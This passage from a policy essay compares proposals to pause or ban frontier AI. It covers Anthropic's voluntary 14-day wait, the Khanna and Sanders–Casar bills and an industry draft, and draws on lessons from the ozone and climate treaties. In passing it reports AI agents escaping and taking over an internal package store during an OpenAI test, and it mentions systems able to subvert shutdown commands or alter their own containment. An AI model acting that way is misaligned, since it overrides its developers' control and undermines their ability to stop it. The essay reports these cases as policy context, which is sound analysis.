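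Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the fourth principle. For a trial period, it will wait 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, it will still use models it has judged safe for internal use to do security and safety research. It also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along by then. Small-scale research and development continued.

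Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is some evidence that a company can use a pause well. But the count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and Anthropic itself decides whether January's progress is good enough.

### Two bills and an industry draft

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The agency would license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors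 inside every frontier company. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, so legislators would need to word this provision carefully to avoid making such tests illegal.

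Khanna describes the target as "AI that can train itself" and accepts that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. On that reading, his ban would restrict developers little at first and more as models improved, while the licensing rules would affect them immediately. He also wants a treaty with China on the same subject, and argues that a closed society has even more reason to fear losing control of such systems.

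The Sanders–Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause training or modifying any system above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Standard reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

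Casar says the bill also targets recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also pointed to its ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. So the broadest of these proposals contains several targeted measures, which Congress could pass separately.

Unlike weapons design, which is fairly easy to separate from other work, helping to create superintelligence is something almost any good coding model could do. The reach of the restriction on systems that could help would therefore depend on how much help a system must be able to give before it is covered.

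The October draft, by contrast, would limit government power over AI. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI and a critic of the draft, says it would override certain state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm (Common Dreams, 2026). He also says that the AI industry wrote it and that it is the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. The exact wording matters because a court could read "imminent" as meaning hours or months.

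The table compares the proposals. In most of their summaries, the sponsors don't say who has the burden of proof, so the last column is based on who would have to act for work to continue or stop.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Trigger | How it ends | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | Using a new model to improve the next generation | A large gain in capability | After 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it | Nobody has to prove anything for the basic wait |
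| Amodei's blocking powers | Release, training or internal use of a model | Unacceptable risk, or a failure to meet the standard | When the authorities lift the block | Developers must meet the standards; officials must justify a block |
| Anthropic's own wait | Research use of a new model to make the next one more capable | A model that advances the frontier | After 14 days | Nobody outside Anthropic checks it by law |
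| Khanna's ban | Models that improve themselves or change their own controls | Self-improvement or self-modification | When safeguards exist and the agency approves | Developers must win approval |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training, modifying or first deploying advanced systems | 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | When the department has staff and rules | Nobody can end it by proving a system safe |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Abilities beyond people's in most domains, or enough to destroy or disempower humanity | Never | No proof of safety would lift it |
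| October draft | Only models the government is able to block | Imminent catastrophic harm | Not known | The government must show the harm |

The standard in the October draft works particularly badly for automated research. The harm from a model that speeds up research would come through a successor, perhaps several generations later, so officials could hardly ever call it imminent. They also could not have used the power against OpenAI's July test. Agents had taken over an internal package store, but nobody could have shown that a catastrophe was imminent. A high standard protects developers from officials who want to block a model for political reasons, but a lower standard with a quick appeal to a court would give some of the same protection without requiring officials to wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

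The end of the Sanders–Casar pause depends on an administrative event, not on whether frontier AI has become safer. A president who disliked AI could extend the pause for years by keeping the department short of staff, while one who liked it could appoint people quickly and have them write weak rules. Khanna's ban has a similar weakness, though it at least requires an agency to approve the activity itself.

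### What a waiting period would limit

If developers needed no time to design, train or test a model, only the wait would limit how many generations of models, each helping to build the next, could fit in a year. The maximum would be 365 divided by the wait in days, or about 26 generations with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

Developers need time for the other work, and AI may shorten that time. The last two columns of the table add invented figures for that work, 120 days per generation in the first and 20 in the second.

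| Wait | Wait is the only delay | Other work takes 120 days | Other work takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 3.0 a year | 18.3 a year |
| 14 days | 26 a year | 2.7 a year | 10.7 a year |
| 60 days | 6 a year | 2.0 a year | 4.6 a year |
| 90 days | 4 a year | 1.7 a year | 3.3 a year |

Anthropic's wait makes little difference while the other work is slow. If AI cut that work to 20 days, the pace would still more than triple with a 14-day wait, from 3.0 generations a year to 10.7. A 90-day wait would hold it to 3.3, hardly faster than before. A long wait can therefore limit the pace, and it matters most when AI speeds up the other work, which is the situation Amodei fears.

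But it would gain less time than he hoped in September. If critical capabilities were three generations away, three 90-day waits would delay them by at most nine months. Three of Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay them by six weeks. Gaining his "extra year or two" would require at least four 90-day waits, or extensions, or the use of the blocking powers.

The wait also limits the number of steps but not their size. A developer could make each generation a much bigger improvement, perhaps by training for longer. It could also take many steps, each too small to count as a large gain in capability, though measuring the gain since the last model that completed a wait would prevent this. And while a new model waits, the developer can keep using its predecessor to help develop the next one, so research continues without the newest model.

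Whether people could learn enough during the wait depends on its length. OpenAI needed 12 days in July just to stop its escaped agents, so 14 days would leave little time to study an unfamiliar model. The laboratory trial of novices building a virus ran for eight weeks, so a similar trial would barely fit into 60 days, and researchers would have to analyse the results much faster than they did then. Ninety days looks more useful, though nobody has published a study showing how long evaluators need.

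Anthropic's exception for safety research could also cause problems, because a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety research. An embedded evaluator could check such claims if the company let them see the work.

### Defining what the law bans

In September, Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their summary from the start of the month covered AI that matched or exceeded people across a broad range of tasks, including any system that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have outlawed models already on sale. Their release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds people "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

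The first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described an even broader ban that included systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In the later release, the new department would instead supervise the removal of those abilities. This change is sensible because a developer can sometimes train a bad tendency out of a model, and destroying the model would prevent anyone from studying how the tendency arose.

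The introduced definition is still hard to apply. It doesn't specify which people the AI has to outperform, or how many domains count as "most". AI abilities are also uneven. A system might be far better than any person at hacking and AI research but worse than an average adult at half of all ordinary tasks. It would not meet the first part of the definition, though it might be the most worrying system. The second part would then have to cover it, but the only conclusive test of whether a system can disempower humanity would be too dangerous to run.

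The more basic problem is that a ban defined by its outcome may not apply until the system already exists and someone has copied it. The threat of prison doesn't fully solve this, because prosecutors would have to show that the developer was reckless, which usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The developer could reply that nobody had foreseen the result. Legislators can avoid this problem by regulating something observable earlier, as the pause does with its compute threshold, though compute is a rough measure of danger.

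In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed restricting the combination of three properties: autonomy (the ability to act for long periods without supervision), generality (competence across many kinds of task) and intelligence (high performance at those tasks). Developers could keep building systems that are strong in one or two of these, such as a protein-folding model, which is highly capable but narrow and doesn't pursue goals on its own, or a general assistant that answers questions and leaves the actions to people. Aguirre would apply the strictest rules to systems that are strong in all three.

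This has an advantage over a ban on outcomes because developers partly choose these properties when they decide which tasks to train for and how long a system may act alone. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, uses a similar idea. Its definition of artificial superintelligence includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket. The bill counts a system as advanced above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold.

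But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add afterwards. A programmer can turn a general model into an agent, so the developer of a supposedly passive assistant has not really kept the three apart. If the weights are public, anyone can do this. The rule would also affect some of the industry's main products, because companies already sell capable general agents. Someone would still have to decide how much of each property is too much. Besides restricting the combination, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computation used to train and run models.

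The combination also doesn't match automated research exactly. A system that only designed and trained AI models might be narrow by Aguirre's standard and still start the acceleration. A rule about the activity, like Khanna's, would cover such a system better. The two kinds of rule complement each other, though together they would restrict much of what frontier companies now want to build.

### The argument over a pause

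Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. He argues that careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk very small, and that several companies and countries can build powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part. He therefore thinks Anthropic does more good by showing that safe practices are possible and pushing its competitors to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

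Developers' choices affect the risk, but the argument also needs the premise that good choices can make the risk small enough for systems much more capable than today's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this premise without explaining why he believes it. Anthropic has promised to stop if safe development proves impossible, but thezvi doubts that it would realise in time that it had to. The promise would be worth more if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

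thezvi also wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, to which his worry about authoritarian states would hardly apply. Amodei's own proposal faces a version of that worry about China. Two 90-day waits add up to about six months, which is how long the drafters of the MIRI treaty think a Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. The comparison exaggerates the cost, because research continues during a wait. But Amodei replies that America is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as export controls. That reply would also support a short pause.

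Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposal is too weak. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that it would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation above supports him on the 14-day wait and the size of each step. He is less clearly right about the number of generations, since a 90-day wait could keep that close to the present rate. His claim also leaves out the agency's power to block training. Whether that power would slow the industry depends on how strictly the agency used it, and Yoon has good reason not to assume that it would be strict.

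Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to support a law based on it. Amodei says he will make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. He wants states to be free to go further than federal law, yet the draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted would override some state laws. Bullock suggests that Anthropic regards its support for the draft as a mistake, but he doesn't find that plausible. Whether Anthropic would support a strong law affects what Congress is likely to pass if companies have a large say in the wording, but not whether the five principles are good policy. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and asks Anthropic to endorse it publicly.

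In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the more fundamental objection that regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine what dangers a model may pose in future. Companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

If Westover and Sheffield are right about the science, an agency couldn't reliably apply Amodei's second and fifth principles. It would approve dangerous models and might block harmless ones. Poor tests would weaken the waiting period less, because it applies to every large advance and doesn't require anyone to judge the particular model dangerous. An agency could also respond to poor tests by refusing approval whenever it was unsure, as a strict safety case would require. Westover and Sheffield are presumably right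 that commercial and political pressure would make this hard.

Their objection also applies to the two bills. Khanna's agency would license models one at a time, and so would Sanders and Casar's proposed department after their pause ended. If case-by-case judgement can't work, only the permanent ban would remain, and someone would still have to judge which systems it covered.

### Where the proposals stand

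Sanders introduced the Senate version of his bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Congress has passed neither. If they are not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to treat a pause and a ban on superintelligence as priorities from their first day.

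Khanna had only a plan and a summary of his bill when Stan reported on it on 29 September, and he too would have to start again in January. He also supports the Sanders–Casar bill, so he evidently doesn't see a ban on self-improvement as a replacement for a wider pause. Amodei's principles are an outline that a legislator would have to turn into a bill. The October text is known only as a draft.

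Any of the stricter proposals would face opposition from President Trump. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Khanna's licences and the approvals in the Sanders–Casar bill would conflict with that policy. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

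A requirement for independent evaluators inside the companies may have the best chance of becoming law. Khanna and Amodei both propose one, and Amodei says that the voluntary accord companies signed at the White House in September recommends similar steps. Several companies have begun to let evaluators in, but thezvi reports that these companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require that access, and evaluators who had it could report whether a company was keeping to its waiting period and how much of its research was still done by people.

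## What the ozone and climate agreements teach

Governments faced a similar choice over pollution decades before these bills. To protect the ozone layer, they banned a list of chemicals and let the industries that used them carry on. Slowing climate change requires them to cut emissions from coal, oil and gas, which supply most of the world's energy. People on both sides of the AI debate cite these agreements, but each comparison holds only in part.

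### Banning a list of chemicals

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, drift up to it and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs and halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Every country has since ratified it, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

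The original terms only required developed countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and stop increasing their use of halons. As evidence of the damage grew, governments turned the cut into a phase-out and added more chemicals. The current text, in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has separate articles for ten groups of chemicals.

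Officials can calculate a country's consumption from production and trade records:

consumption = the sum, over all listed chemicals in a group, of weight × (production + imports − exports)

A chemical's weight is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys, relative to a tonne of CFC-11. Halon 1301 has a weight of 10, so one tonne of it counts as ten tonnes. HCFC-22, a refrigerant, has a weight of 0.055, so a tonne of it counts as 55 kilograms.

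Governments can exempt uses they agree are essential, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers while manufacturers developed alternatives. Some uses are very hard to replace. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists halon 1301 in civil aviation among the matters delegates were still discussing after almost four decades. The limits also leave out feedstocks, which factories use up in making other chemicals.

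The trade rules gave countries a strong reason to join. Members may not trade listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers. Members also have to license imports and exports, which helps customs officers detect smuggling.

Developing countries got later deadlines, and wealthier ones pay into a fund that covers the extra cost of switching. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three years. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of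 CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than the fund received for 2024–2026 and a little over half of the agency's minimum estimate.

### What the ban achieved

According to KT Press, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and people still have refrigerators and air conditioning. WMO reports that levels of these chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

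The ozone hole still varies from year to year. In September 2026 it reached 10.5 million square miles, its largest extent in a decade, because of an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimates that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Researchers can separate the treaty's effect from the weather's because they understand the chemistry.

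The list has also had failures. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added HFCs to the treaty only in 2016, through the Kigali Amendment, which requires an 80% cut in consumption by 2047.

Cheating has also occurred. In 2018, scientists disclosed unexpected emissions of CFC-11 from the years after 2012 (Shrestha, 2019, *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer*). Today, the HFC-23 emissions that countries report similarly differ from the amount scientists infer from measurements of the air. Monitoring the atmosphere lets governments check on each other without relying on self-reported figures.

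The feedstock exemption has also turned out worse than its drafters expected. They assumed that factories would let only about 0.5% of these chemicals escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that continuing industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Delegates tried to deal with feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

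A ban on production also leaves old stock in use. Vietnam alone had about 49,000 tonnes of HFCs and their predecessors in its equipment in 2024. If all of these gases leaked, they would warm the climate as much as 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### From emission targets to fossil fuels

The early climate agreements limited emissions and left governments to decide which fuels to burn. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries, with penalties for missing them. According to *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance*, these countries chose their own targets, wrote them down in the final hours of the talks, and handed them to the treaty's secretariat without further negotiation.

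The Kyoto Protocol set no targets for developing countries, which gave its American opponents their best argument. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 despite heavy Senate opposition, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001 (The National, *A quarter of a century on what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve*, 2022). Browne argues that Kyoto failed from the start largely because it had "actual teeth" (*The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength*, 2025).

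The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country write its own pledge and imposes no penalty for missing it. More than 190 parties joined on these terms. Even with obligations this light, President Trump said the United States would leave, and it sent no delegation to the 2025 UN climate conference.

Neither treaty restricts fossil fuels directly. Yet they produce more than 75% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to a Colombian delegate quoted in Capital FM's *UN climate talks fail to secure new fossil fuel promises* (2025). Governments first agreed to "transition away" from fossil fuels at the 2023 conference in Dubai, but they set no schedule for any country or fuel.

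Campaigners have proposed a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty that would go much further. Governments would stop new coal, oil and gas projects, wind down existing production, and help workers and poorer countries adapt. This is probably the closest proposal in climate policy to a halt. By late 2025 fewer than 20 governments supported negotiating it. Most were small island states, and none were among the largest producers.

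At the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries wanted a faster move away from fossil fuels, but the final text didn't mention fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia were reportedly unwilling to accept a plan for phasing them out, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*. Brazil promised to write such a plan outside the formal talks, and Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a separate conference. McDonnell (2025), in *COP30 falls short of ambitious deal*, describes the result as mostly agreements to make further plans.

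The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, did worse, ending on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains that decisions require consensus, so any one of the nearly 200 countries can block them. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected a draft with no explicit reference to fossil fuels, while Russia refused to accept such a reference, according to Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). Delegates did agree on 36 narrower items, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports.

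The Montreal Protocol is less vulnerable to a single objector. If its members can't reach consensus on tightening the limits for a listed chemical, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. The change then binds every member.

### Replacing the source

Even strong climate policy mostly changes where energy comes from. A driver who switches from diesel to electric still drives, and a family with a heat pump still has a warm house. The rejected Antalya draft called for raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035. More than 80 countries supported that goal anyway, according to IO+'s *Climate summit fails to reach agreement* (2026).

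Electrification alone does not remove the source of harm, because more than half of the world's electricity still comes from fossil fuels, about a third from coal and another fifth from gas. Governments also have to replace coal and gas power stations, which is possible because an electric car runs equally well on power from a wind farm.

Climate negotiators also know roughly what each cut achieves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At about 40 billion tonnes a year:

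warming per year = 0.45 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.018°C

That is nearly 0.2°C per decade, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect whether it comes from a power station in Poland or a lorry in Peru. Measurement doesn't settle the politics, and at Antalya, Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya tried to delay the IPCC's next major reports. But governments that disagree about who should cut emissions and who should pay can at least calculate what they are dividing up.

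Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in some ways and the climate problem in others.

| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Found for most uses | Available for much power, heating and transport | Narrow tools for some tasks, none for general ability |
| Producers | Fairly few chemical companies | Producers in many countries, users in all of them | Few developers and chipmakers, but anyone can copy published weights |
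| Measurement | Tonnes, weighted by known harm | Tonnes of carbon dioxide, with known warming | Training calculations, only loosely related to danger |
| Reversibility | Ozone recovers over decades | Much of the warming lasts for centuries | Operators can switch off a closed model but can't recall published weights |
| Speed | Decades | Decades | Months |

### Can governments list AI's dangers?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised models, with a single international body carrying out the most advanced AI research. It cites the move from CFCs to HFCs under the ozone treaty as a precedent for such cooperation, and claims that most current AI development could continue.

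The Montreal Protocol shows that nearly every government can agree to stop something profitable. But it phased out named chemicals, so it is a better precedent for targeted measures than for a moratorium on advanced models. The equivalent of a moratorium would have been a ban on developing new refrigerants until chemists could prove that all of them were safe.

The ozone approach suits the sale of synthetic DNA particularly well, because screeners already work from lists of dangerous sequences. Governments could also copy the trade rule by forbidding laboratories to buy from suppliers in countries that don't require screening. That would address the problem of the one supplier who doesn't screen orders, without restricting AI development.

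The approach works much less well for AI models. A chemist can identify CFC-11 before anyone produces it in bulk, and a factory can stop making it while still making other chemicals. Developers often discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it, and they can't easily separate those abilities from the useful ones.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and money for the countries that would otherwise have lost out. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. But the scientific consensus was incomplete when governments signed in September 1987, months before scientists established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments began with a partial cut and tightened it as the evidence came in, so uncertainty about AI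 is no reason to delay a first agreement.

Updating the list fast enough is the harder problem. Governments took 29 years to add HFCs to the treaty. Open AI models trail the best closed ones by months, so an AI list updated at that rate would always be out of date. A standing agency could revise it faster, but only for dangers that testers had recognised. No list would cover the unidentified pathways in the earlier risk formula.

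### Is general capability like carbon?

Someone who wants a halt can answer that the biological, cyber and control risks all come from general capability, much as climate harms come from carbon emissions. On this view, governments should limit general capability itself instead of addressing each danger separately, and a compute threshold would work like a limit on emissions.

This argument has some merit, because models became good at attacking networks as their general reasoning and coding improved. A limit on those general abilities would also cover dangers that nobody has listed.

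But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, while a capable model may help a hospital or a criminal, depending on who uses it and what safeguards it has. Computation also has no equivalent of the 0.45°C figure, so governments that capped it would not know how much risk they were removing.

The larger difference is in the availability of substitutes. Wind power can replace coal because it supplies the electricity people wanted from coal. People want frontier AI for its general capability, which is what a halt would limit. A halt would therefore be more like capping the world's energy use than closing coal plants, and hardly any government has proposed such a cap.

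The comparison works better if carbon stands for the present way of building AI, which produces capable systems that nobody can fully control. Clean energy would then be a way of building equally capable systems that people could reliably direct and shut down. Governments could phase out the old method as the new one became available. No such method exists yet, so a ban now would come before the substitute. People who are confident that researchers will find one soon can accept a halt fairly easily because they expect it to be short, while anyone who expects the search to take decades is being asked to give up much more.

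The dispute over carbon capture closely resembles the dispute over AI safeguards. At the COP31 talks in Antalya, Saudi Arabia wanted governments to expand equipment that traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, which would allow people to go on burning fossil fuels. Opponents feared that companies would use the promise of capture to justify more production, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Critics of model-by-model regulation similarly fear that approvals would let AI companies carry on as before. AI safeguards are harder to check, though, because engineers can measure the carbon that escapes from a chimney, while testers have no comparable way to measure the risk that remains after a safeguard is applied.

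Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers the climate treaties as models for AI and notes that many scholars praise Paris for letting each country set its own target. Whether that would work for AI depends on how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing one. The total risk is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, and it falls to about 23% if half of them stop. If each has a 50% chance instead, stopping half of them reduces the total only from 99.9% to 97%. Voluntary pledges that only some developers make would therefore help in the first case, much as partial participation does with carbon, but would be close to useless in the second.

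### False alarms and disasters that governments prevented

In the Breakthrough Journal essay, the lesson of environmental history is instead that predictions of catastrophe deserve suspicion and that the remedies usually turn out to be modest. Some predictions have failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened.

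The ozone case supports only half of the lesson. The remedy had a modest effect on the economy as a whole, and most people noticed little more than a change in their spray cans. But the scientists who warned about ozone loss were right, and the chemicals that caused it needed an almost total ban. If governments had dismissed the warning because earlier ones had proved wrong, the damage would have been severe.

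A disaster that people prevent can later look like a false alarm. With ozone, researchers can tell the two apart by calculating what would have happened without the treaty. Nobody could do that calculation for an AI halt, so if no catastrophe followed, supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the halt had prevented one or the danger had never existed.

Climate change doesn't fit the pattern of exaggeration followed by a cheap fix either. The Antalya draft accepted that temperatures would probably pass 1.5°C in the coming years, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The remedies are expensive and slow to introduce, though some have been available for decades.

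### Broughel's lessons from Kyoto

*Rules for Robots*, by James Broughel, compares the AI debate with the climate debate of the 1990s. Broughel is an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation. He takes his framework from Fred Smith, the institute's founder, who set it out in the closing chapter of its 1997 book on the costs of Kyoto.

The framework has three steps. Scientists judge whether artificial general intelligence is possible and when it might arrive. Economists judge whether its risks would be existential, moderate or absent. Policymakers then ask whether any policy could achieve the desired outcome, and with what drawbacks. They should complete these steps before choosing between prevention, such as bans and licences, and resilience, which relies on markets and the greater wealth they create.

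Broughel compares resilience and prevention in eight scenarios. Resilience is the better choice in four of them, and either strategy might be better in the other four. Since prevention is never clearly the better choice, he concludes that resilience should be the default.

Counting scenarios this way proves very little. In the four that favour resilience, the danger is either absent or impossible to prevent, so prevention is the worse choice by definition. The debate about a halt concerns only the other four, where the framework is inconclusive. The framework also does not account for how likely each scenario is. If a risk is existential, extra wealth is not much help afterwards, a difficulty Broughel partly recognises when he writes that society may have only one chance to respond.

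He is more careful than his table suggests. He accepts that prevention is sometimes more effective, and says strict limits could be reasonable if certain software would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce, which supports a targeted measure. He also warns that a pause might increase the risk by holding back responsible developers while rogue states or criminals carried on.

Broughel doesn't document Kyoto's cost or its effect on emissions. Project Syndicate's *Eyes wide shut on global warming* addresses both more directly, quoting the economist Robert Stavins, who called the treaty "too little, too fast". Kyoto required expensive cuts straight away, but only from countries expected to produce about half of the world's emissions by mid-century.

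Broughel's claim that the United States roughly met what would have been its Kyoto target without joining doesn't fit the official figures. His source is a post on Watts Up With That, a blog known for its scepticism about climate science. The target was an average of 7% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. American emissions fell during that period, partly because of a recession and cheap gas that replaced coal, but in 2012 they were still slightly above the 1990 level. The fall shows that a cheaper substitute can achieve some of what a treaty would, but frontier AI has no such substitute.

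Kyoto's poor coverage is a good reason to doubt any halt that only one country observes. It is a weaker argument against a worldwide halt, because the Montreal Protocol also set binding limits and every country joined it. Barrett et al. (2024), who prefer narrow binding agreements to broad climate conferences, cite Montreal and the convention on pollution from ships as evidence that such agreements work.

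Browne's point about enforcement therefore needs a condition. Countries accepted strict rules on CFCs because substitutes made compliance fairly cheap, the fund helped pay for it, and staying out meant losing trade. A treaty to halt frontier AI could copy the trade rule, because few companies make advanced chips and members could refuse to sell them to outsiders. The fund would be much harder to copy. Governments have struggled to finance the ozone fund, which pays for refrigerators, and an AI fund would have to compensate countries for the benefits of systems that nobody had built.
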